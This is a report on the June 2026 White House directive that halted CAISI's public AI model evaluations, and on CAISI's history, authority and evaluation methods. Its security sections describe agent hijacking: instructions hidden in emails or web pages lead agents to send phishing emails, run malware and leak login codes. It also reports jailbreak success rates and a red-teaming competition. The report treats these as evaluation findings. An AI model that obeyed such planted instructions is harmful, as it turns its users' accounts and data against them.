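# The White House order that stopped CAISI from publishing AI model evaluations (June 2026)

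## What is CAISI, and why does the US government test AI models?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government unit that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. Among other things, it examines whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. In June 2026, Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

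The unit began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took the name CAISI in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has been called NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). How much the June directive changed depends partly on CAISI's earlier duty to publish, which was very limited on paper.

### Frontier models and evaluations

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model that counted as frontier in 2024 no longer does.

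An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities, its security, or its safeguards, which are the measures meant to make it refuse or fail at harmful requests. The US institute's first published evaluation of an unreleased model, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* of November 2024, combined several methods. The testers asked the model questions with known answers and usually had another model grade the replies. They also ran agent tasks, in which the model uses software tools to work toward a goal step by step until it succeeds or runs out of steps. Scientific experts watched the model at work to judge its abilities more closely. Machine-learning specialists attacked the safeguards, a practice called red teaming, to find "jailbreaks", which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

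Scores from such tests mean little on their own, so the testers ran comparison models too. The new Claude solved 13 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges (32.5%), and the best of the other models solved 14 (35%). NIST warned that small gaps might fall within the margin of error. It called the findings preliminary because time and resources had been short, and it invited feedback from other scientists. The methods were still unsettled more than a year later, in January 2026, when CAISI asked for comments on draft guidance for automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can run and score. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

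A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the developer releases the model, so the government needs the developer's help to do it. The company gets the findings while it can still change the product. In the Claude evaluation, the testers reported to Anthropic before the launch, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) did the same for OpenAI with its o1 model. Developers often also provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, according to NIST's May 2026 release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers can then measure what the model is able to do, including things it would normally refuse to do.

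Once a model is on the market, the tester needs less from the company. The tester needs nothing from the company if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. CAISI evaluated one such model, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. If testers find a problem in an open-weight model, they can warn users but cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

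A pre-deployment report may contain facts that only the company and the testers know, but anyone with enough computing power, including a foreign intelligence service, can repeat a test on an open-weight model. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Its publications page at NIST has reports on only a handful of models, so most of this work was out of public view well before the June directive.

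### Why a government would want to test them

Developers already test their own models, but one reason for the government to test them too is to give others more warning. In *Kicking the Tires*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Ball and Frazier (2026) argue that AI companies increasingly know what their models can do weeks or months before the people who must defend against misuse can prepare. They are referring to small businesses, nonprofits and local governments with mediocre computer security.

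One example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from general release in 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Some observers dismissed the decision as publicity. Britain's AI Security Institute then tested the model and found that it could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. As a government laboratory with no product to sell, the institute could offer sceptics better evidence than the company's word.

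The Trump administration gave another reason for testing in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 (archived in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan argues that because America leads in AI, the dangers in its frontier models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. On this view, the government tests American models partly to learn about future Chinese ones.

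These reasons lead to different conclusions about publishing. A warning is useless unless it reaches the people at risk, but security officials tend to keep previews of an adversary's future capabilities to themselves.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023. That week the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, especially by evaluating the most advanced models. The institute's remit also included standards for safety and security testing, ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and test environments for outside researchers. The department promised to involve universities and civil society as well as industry.

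The institute got regular access to unreleased models the following summer. On 29 August 2024 it announced a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release and work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements, in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

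The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements made no provision for public transparency about testing and left out some frontier companies. The institute still published its reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The American side included its findings on Claude's abilities in biology, but the British side withheld its own.

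President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived, and on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would be renamed CAISI. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had for too long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits.

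The new mission dropped content authentication and civil society but added a good deal of work on foreign competition. The word "safety" remained only in the unit's old name. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in foreign models, and resist what the department regarded as burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. It also became the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing.

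It is less clear how much CAISI's daily work changed. In May 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that CAISI had kept testing models, though many had expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI. CAISI also continued its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, under renegotiated terms, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that month.

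Under Lutnick's mission list, CAISI was to lead "unclassified evaluations", meaning tests whose content and results are not state secrets. An agency can choose not to publish unclassified reports, and nothing in the list required CAISI to publish its results.

### A unit without legal powers

CAISI cannot make a company hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. Companies work with it "on a voluntary basis", according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from July 2026, says that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

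Ball and Frazier doubt that the president could give it such powers without Congress, though they call their review preliminary. The most likely legal basis is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Biden relied on for the testing requirement in his 2023 order. One part of the act lets the president make firms accept and prioritise defence contracts, and another lets the president pay for the production of critical goods. A third lets the government gather information from industry, but officials have mostly used it to look for weak points in supply chains. Ball and Frazier conclude that compulsory disclosure of an AI model does not fit neatly under any of these parts.

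They think companies have reasons to cooperate anyway. No developer wants to have skipped a federal test shortly before a wave of cyberattacks, and voluntary testing may help companies avoid compulsory testing. The Commerce Department as a whole also has stronger tools than CAISI. In 2026 it used export controls to block access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on what happened.

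The missing legal basis also lets the executive branch decide CAISI's mission. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported in June 2026 that CAISI "lacks a formal authorization from Congress". Later that month, a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until such a bill passes, Lutnick can rewrite the mission with an announcement. No statute on CAISI's duties prevented officials from halting its reports.

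### The publishing mandate in the AI Action Plan

The administration's own policy did stand in their way to some extent. The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 gave CAISI seventeen tasks, by NIST's count. One of them is to study frontier models from China and, "as appropriate, publish evaluations" of how far those models follow Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship.

The instruction is narrow, covering only the political slant of Chinese models. Read literally, it does not extend to how well those models write malicious code or how easily an attacker can hijack them. The words "as appropriate" let officials choose what to release, and the item is a recommended policy action, not a legal requirement. It also appears in a passage about free speech and American values, far from the plan's part on national security.

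That later part contains the tasks closest to CAISI's main work. CAISI was to work with developers to evaluate their frontier systems for national-security risks. It was also to examine adversaries' systems for vulnerabilities and malign influence. Neither task's description mentions publication. AGORA's text does include an instruction to publish guidelines, rather than test results, to help other federal agencies run their own evaluations.

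So a ban on publishing any model assessments would conflict with a White House policy that was less than a year old, but only on Chinese models, for which the administration had asked for some public reports. No one had required CAISI to publish assessments of American models, including the unreleased ones it saw under its company agreements, although the old institute had made a habit of publishing.

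### The other offices involved

Four other government bodies appear in this report. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which Congress created in the defence act for fiscal year 2021, coordinates federal cyber policy in the White House. Its director, who has been Cairncross since August 2025, is the president's principal adviser on cyber policy but has no independent legal authority, as Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* explains. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Defense Department's electronic intelligence service and also runs a centre for AI security. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting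 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, made the Treasury, the finance ministry, a leading agency in AI security.

CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was its partner in the 2024 evaluations. UK AISI is part of the Cabinet Office and, like CAISI, lacks direct regulatory powers, but according to Transformer it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more influence within its own government.

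## What was CAISI told in June 2026, and how is it known?

Nearly everything the public knows about the June directive comes from a Wall Street Journal article by Amrith Ramkumar, "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow", published on 9 June 2026. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it reviewed. The halt was to last while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed a week before.

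Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, a summary from the same week, relays more detail. It names Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction but does not name the others. It also says CAISI would probably keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. "Defangs" is a little strong, since CAISI had no legal powers to lose and its testing was expected to continue. The Journal reported that the directive came as officials grew more worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. No official has publicly given that concern as the reason for the directive.

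Nobody has said publicly which day CAISI received the instruction. Between 2 and 9 June seems most likely, because the pause was tied to the executive order. But officials had been drafting the order since at least May, when Trump called off a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, so they could have spoken to CAISI earlier. CAISI's last model evaluation before the Journal's article covered DeepSeek V4 Pro and came out on 1 May, which is too early to narrow the date.

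### How good is the evidence?

Other outlets reported the story within a day, but they were repeating the Journal, so their reports are not separate confirmation. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), published by the technology news site DigiTimes, attributed the news to the Journal and its "multiple people familiar with the matter". On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about "reports" that CAISI had received such an instruction (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The only source he cited for them was Ramkumar's article, and he apparently had no document to cite.

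No written version of the directive had become public by early December 2026. Officials may have given it in a memo or an email, or orally. Gizmodo quotes no wording from it. The summaries describe the halt slightly differently, and without a text there is no way to tell which is most accurate.

There is still good reason to believe that officials gave the instruction. The Journal had more than one source, and the White House did not deny the story when it gave the paper a comment. Five months later an Associated Press report, carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), stated as fact that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". This adds only limited support, because the AP named no source for the statement. The two former officials it relied on elsewhere in the story were discussing whom the centre's staff now report to, and the halt may be among the details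 the AP took from earlier coverage.

There is good evidence that CAISI received an instruction, though no official has confirmed this on the record. The claims that Cairncross was personally involved, that the instruction was linked to the executive order and that testing was expected to continue depend on the Journal's unnamed sources.

### Which reports, and for how long?

It is not clear which models the directive covered. Gizmodo refers to reports on CAISI's "AI model reviews", Hsiao to reports on the capabilities of "leading AI models", and Budd to findings on "frontier AI models". None of them distinguishes American from foreign models. Hsiao's "leading" could include Chinese models, since Budd uses the word for them too.

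The difference matters because the AI Action Plan had asked CAISI for some public reports on Chinese models but had not asked for any on American ones. Budd seems to have feared that the halt would cover both. When he asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", he cited its reports on DeepSeek as examples of work the public needed.

A later CAISI assessment suggests a narrower halt, or one that officials soon relaxed. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's article. CAISI must therefore have published the assessment after the directive. Officials may have meant the halt to cover only American models, made an exception for this one, or lifted the halt without announcing it. They have said nothing in public that settles which explanation is right.

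All the June accounts concern results from tests of particular models. They do not mention CAISI's other papers, such as its guidance on how to run an evaluation, and the centre has continued to issue guidance under its new name. The AP's phrase "its research" is therefore broader than anything the Journal's sources are known to have described.

The only end date given for the pause was the completion of the executive order, and it is unclear when that would be. Trump gave agencies 30 days for most of the order's cyber-defence tasks and 60 days to set up the new testing system, so the last deadline was 1 August. The administration finished the voluntary testing framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but had still not released it in September. If officials meant the pause to end once the framework was ready, CAISI should have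 been free to publish from then on. But the order also requires agencies to "maintain" the classified benchmarking process after they develop it, so in a sense they will be carrying out the order for as long as it is in force. An official who wanted to prolong the pause could say that the work was not finished.

The framework itself may contain rules on what CAISI can publish. Since the White House has kept it back, outsiders cannot check.

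### The White House's reply

The White House's only public response in June came from a spokeswoman, Liz Huston, who told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort, with numerous agencies contributing to its success". Gizmodo, which relayed her statement, also asked the White House and CAISI for comment, but neither responded immediately.

Huston neither confirmed nor denied that anyone had told CAISI to stop publishing. Her statement reads more like a reply to another part of the Journal's story, in which some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Her reference to "numerous agencies" at least partly answers that complaint.

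She did not say who had made the decision, why, or whether it applied to Chinese models. She gave no date for CAISI to resume publishing. It is unclear from her reply whether Trump knew of the instruction or whether Commerce Secretary Lutnick had agreed to it.

### A separate instruction from the executive order

The June directive is separate from Executive Order 14409, though the two are easy to confuse because they became public a week apart and the order set up a testing process with classified benchmarks. The order's text in the Federal Register does not mention CAISI or forbid anyone from publishing an evaluation. It mentions NIST, CAISI's parent agency, once, as the channel through which other agencies are to consult the Commerce Secretary.

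The order's secrecy applies to a new process for measuring what models can do in cyber operations. It does not cover biology, chemistry or Chinese censorship, which are all on CAISI's list of subjects. Agencies are still to share the new cyber assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Budd took this passage to mean that the NSA's director decides when sharing is appropriate. The wording leaves some room for that, because the order gives "such a determination" to the director right after the clause on sharing. The more natural reading is that the director determines which models count as covered frontier models, since that is what the agencies are to "determine" earlier in the same paragraph. On either reading, the passage is about assessments made under the new process and gives the NSA no say over CAISI's own reports.

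Lawyers who read the order when it came out did not see it as restricting CAISI. *New AI Executive Order*, a Jenner & Block note for companies that develop advanced models, described the order as building in some ways on existing voluntary arrangements, including CAISI's recently expanded testing agreements. Officials had to give a further instruction to stop CAISI from publishing. The known link between the two is that the order set how long the halt would last.

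The order also leaves unchanged the authority that the law gives departments and their heads. Lutnick therefore had as much power over CAISI on 3 June as on 1 June, so it is odd that a White House cyber official was giving the unit instructions.

### Could the National Cyber Director give CAISI orders?

Cairncross probably could not have done so on his own office's authority, because the office's job is to coordinate. President George W. Bush had appointed a White House cybersecurity coordinator and President Obama kept the role, but the first Trump administration abolished it in 2018. A commission on cyber strategy then urged Congress to put a replacement into law, and Congress created the office Cairncross holds.

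Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, cites an early assessment by John Costello and Mark Montgomery, who found that the law gave the office's director "few authorities independent of those already vested in the president". They thought that how much the director achieves depends on being close to the president and having the president's confidence. The director has no power to oversee what agencies spend on cybersecurity. Frazier wants Congress to let the office "more meaningfully direct the rest of the executive branch", which suggests that the office cannot already tell a Commerce unit what to publish.

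A halt on all of CAISI's model assessments would also go beyond cybersecurity, because it would cover the agency's biological and chemical tests. That would be a problem even if coordinating an agency's work included the right to stop it from publishing.

An instruction from the president could get around these limits. Trump can tell a cabinet secretary how to run a unit that no statute governs, and an aide can pass the message on. Cairncross was well placed to do that, because the executive order has agencies consult the White House chief of staff "through the National Cyber Director", so he was already speaking for the chief of staff on AI testing. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff at the time, was in charge of White House AI policy for eight months of 2026 and coordinated the departments that worked on it, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*.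 An instruction from Cairncross might well have had Wiles's or Trump's backing, though nobody has reported that it did.

Cairncross's authority could also have come through Lutnick, and there is some evidence for this. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information on 12 October, in which a senior Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to co-manage CAISI six months earlier. That would have been in April, well before the directive. If the account is right, Cairncross did not need statutory power over CAISI in June, because he was helping to run it at the invitation of the cabinet secretary in charge. Kratsios's involvement would cover the subjects outside cybersecurity.

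This explanation fits with how Budd addressed his letter about CAISI in June, long before the claim became public. He wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios and sent Lutnick only a copy. Budd may have known or assumed that Cairncross and Kratsios were making the decisions, or he may have written to them simply because they advise the president on cyber policy and science.

The claim still comes from one unnamed official, whose department, Commerce, would benefit if people knew that the White House had shared control of CAISI since the spring. In the same report, a White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce for a plan to move CAISI's leaders to the White House. Nobody has explained whether "co-manage" included the power to stop publication, or whether Lutnick put the arrangement in writing.

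The legal question is therefore unsettled, and no official has publicly named the authority behind the directive. The question may have mattered little in practice, because CAISI had no statutory duty to publish and Lutnick is not known to have objected.

### Official word since June

The White House has not explained the order since then, despite several opportunities. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The AP sent the White House specific questions about the centre for its November story. The White House did not answer them in its statement, which said that Trump had formally set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and had commissioned his science advisers to report on risks.

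Cairncross's office has also declined to release key documents that might clarify the matter, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came after the administration reached an agreement in September with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the voluntary testing framework. The request concerned the framework rather than the June directive, but if the pause really depended on the framework, these documents are among the most likely to mention it.

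Cairncross is now leaving government. *Scoop* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) broke the news for Axios on 19 November, citing sources who called the departure amicable and said he had not wanted to serve another two years. *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) relayed a less friendly account, in which Stephen Miller, by then chief of staff, had pushed for the departure because he thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting director. By early December, no one in the administration, including Davies, had publicly confirmed the directive, denied it or announced its end.

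## What had CAISI published, and how were its evaluations done?

Before the June directive, CAISI had published five reports on particular models. The two from 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, covered American models. The three since then all covered Chinese open-weight models.

| Published | Models assessed | Developer | Tested before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | Yes |
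| 18 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | Yes |
| 30 September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | No |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | No |
| 1 May 2026 | V4 Pro | DeepSeek | No |

The rest of NIST's list for CAISI is mostly guidance, partner agreements and papers on methods, including one on the statistics of testing language models.

### What did the public know about American models?

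OpenAI's o1 was the last American model to get a report of its own. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* came out thirteen days after the model did. Specialists from the NSA and CISA helped the American institute with the cyber tests, and colleagues from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The institute found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. o1 was the only model to solve three of the challenges, all in cryptography.

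o1 performed less impressively in UK AISI's own tests, solving 36% of the apprentice-level cyber challenges while the best comparison model solved 46%. The tested version had trouble using software tools, so the testers adapted their setup to help it recover from errors. They warned that a better-tuned o1 might score higher.

CAISI published nothing similar on an American model between then and the directive. In September 2025 it announced that it had helped OpenAI and Anthropic find security problems in their systems. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is a short notice that links to the companies' own blog posts for details, so the companies decided how much to tell the public about the problems. OpenAI's post described security tests of whole products and joint red teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse.

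CAISI's reports on Chinese models also give scores for the American models it used for comparison. The public knows from these reports, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% of a set of hard hacking challenges in spring 2026. Halting the reports would also cut off scores for American models.

The often-repeated figure of "more than 40" evaluations counts tests CAISI had carried out, not reports it had published. NIST gave the figure in its press release of 5 May 2026 on the new company agreements, writing that CAISI had "completed" that many. It did not explain what counts as one evaluation or whether the total goes back to 2024. The sentence before the figure is about the agreements with AI developers, so the total may leave out the Chinese models. If each of the five published reports counts as one evaluation, at least 35 evaluations had produced no public report, even if the total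 includes all five.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, a mix of public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark.

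The size of the gap depended heavily on the subject. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, repeats many of the scores. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved 73.5% and V3.1 solved 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, they scored 89.8% and 89%.

NIST's main claim was that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" in software engineering and cyber. The difference in cyber was larger than this suggests, at least 30 percentage points on both tests in the later table. The software engineering claim is easier to misread because it holds only in relative terms. On SWE-Bench Verified, where models fix real faults in public code, Opus 4 scored 66.7% and V3.1 scored 54.8%, a gap of 12 percentage points, or about 22% more tasks.

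CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-5. The result was surprising because DeepSeek's list prices were low. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, explains that the total bill includes retries and calls to software tools, which offset much of DeepSeek's price advantage. The result still depends heavily on which models are compared. CAISI acknowledged limits to comparing costs directly, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

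### What did the security and censorship tests measure?

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in outside material that an AI agent reads, such as emails or web pages, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than those built on American frontier models. In one test that Ticong describes, the original R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the American models.

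CAISI described its current hijacking test, HijackEval, more fully in NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which it published after the directive. The model being tested acts as an agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI plants attacks in this material and checks whether the agent carries out all or part of the attacker's task. It tries public attacks on a practice set of scenarios, picks the one that works best against each model, and measures its success on a separate set. It also uses an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to the model.

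American models can also be hijacked. CAISI helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model, though some models were hijacked far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones, but not vice versa.

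In the jailbreak tests, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, while the American comparison models complied with 8%. A model can comply without giving useful help. CAISI's later tests also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, but its biology test still does not check whether the answers are accurate.

To test for censorship, CAISI asked politically sensitive questions and checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these as the American models did. The rates were fairly low. According to Ticong, V3.1 matched CCP talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

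CAISI used a larger set of questions to evaluate Kimi K2 Thinking in December, so NIST warned against comparing the new scores with the old ones. Kimi matched about 26% of the talking points in Chinese but 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the problem.

### The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation of May 2026

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* mainly found that the model was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, but was about eight months behind the American frontier. The report covers only capability and cost. It has no results on hijacking, jailbreaks or CCP narratives, although CCP narratives were the only subject the AI Action Plan had asked CAISI to publish on.

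CAISI chose nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. These are the percentages it reported, with the overall capability score in the last row.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hard hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
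| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real code | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Expert science problems | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
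| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall score | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

Two of the benchmarks, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, were "held out", meaning their tasks were not public. If test questions are on the internet, a model may have seen them in training, so its score may partly measure memory. A developer can also tune a model to do well on famous tests. CAISI built PortBench itself. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are slightly less secret because they belong to an outside foundation and may have reached a few other companies.

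CAISI also took steps to make the comparison fair. It ran V4 Pro on servers it rented, using the settings DeepSeek recommends, including maximum reasoning. It then ran the GPQA-Diamond test and got the same result DeepSeek had published, which suggests that it had set the model up properly. On agent tasks, every model had the same supporting software and the same limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Without a common limit, a model could score higher just by using more tokens.

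DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the maximum-effort version of the model as level with the best closed models on many measures. CAISI agreed that, on the tests DeepSeek had picked, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. But on CAISI's own tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The cost result had also changed since September. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model close enough to V4 Pro in price and ability for a fair comparison. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. CAISI counted only tasks that both models had solved, so that a model would not appear cheaper because it gave up early. CAISI published this finding even though it was unwelcome to a government that wanted to show American AI ahead.

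### How do test scores become a lag in months?

Averaging the percentages would be misleading because benchmarks differ in difficulty. A rise from 90% to 95% on an easy test may mean less than a rise from 30% to 35% on a hard one. CAISI addresses this with item response theory (IRT), a statistical method for school and psychological tests, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question.

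CAISI starts with a table of which models solved which tasks. It then looks for one capability number per model and one difficulty number per task that together fit the table best. In the simple version of IRT that CAISI uses, the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − capability) / 400))

NIST writes the same relation with natural logarithms, then sets the scale so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves the task half the time, so its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 on the same task, so it succeeds in 10 of every 11 attempts, or about 91%. The same increase would raise a 10% chance of success to about 53%.

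GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro, which multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93% chance of solving it. V4 Pro's score of 800 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other models and tasks, because adding 100 points to all of them would not change any prediction.

The scale also lets CAISI compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough of the benchmarks overlap. The V4 Pro chart combined 16 benchmarks and 35 models, including older models tested on older benchmarks. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking challenges and used the same method to estimate a score of 32% on the full set.

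To convert points to months, CAISI plots each model's capability against its release date. It counts a model as frontier if it beat every earlier model from the same country, and it draws separate trend lines through the American and Chinese frontier models. The lag is the horizontal distance on this chart, which is the time between an American model reaching a given level and a Chinese model matching it. V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind. The two countries' frontiers had generally been about that far apart.

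NIST gave a margin of error for V4 Pro's capability (28 points either way) but none for the lag. If the American frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight months after GPT-5, it gained almost 60 points a month, so a 28-point error in capability means an error of about two weeks in the lag. The choice of tests matters far more, since DeepSeek's selection suggested a lag of only about two months.

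### How good is the method?

Although V4 Pro was eight months behind overall, it beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience. Some of those differences are small enough to be chance. Most of its deficit came from hacking, PortBench and the abstract puzzles. These may be better tests of ability than the mathematics tests, where most of the models had nearly perfect scores and so were hard to tell apart. But two of the three are not public, so outsiders cannot check the tasks or the scoring.

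The results also show a weakness in the simple form of IRT. It gives each model a single capability number, so a model with a higher number should do better on every task. Opus 4.6 is about 200 points above V4 Pro, yet it did worse in mathematics. The overall score therefore averages different skills and depends on how they are weighted. CAISI weighted the five domains equally. Abstract reasoning has only one benchmark in the table, so its puzzles apparently counted for as much as the three mathematics tests together. Other reasonable weights could have given a shorter or longer lag.

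A more technical concern is the small number of models. School tests have thousands of students, while AI evaluations have a few dozen models and far more questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions and found that the estimation tools able to handle large benchmarks can rank models unreliably when there are few models or their abilities are unevenly spread. The paper did not test CAISI's own analysis. CAISI's 35 models are few by the standards of exam research, but its version of IRT estimates fewer quantities than more elaborate versions, which should make its results more stable. NIST has not named the estimation tool it used, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the paper's findings apply to CAISI's analysis.

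Criticism of the September 2025 report was more political. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called it a "hit piece" meant to protect American companies. Hartford develops AI models without the usual safeguards, so has a stake in the argument, but some of the objections are fair. CAISI used private benchmarks that nobody else could reproduce, and it checked models for Chinese government narratives but not for American ones. The press release also quoted Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates", which is out of place beside a neutral measurement.

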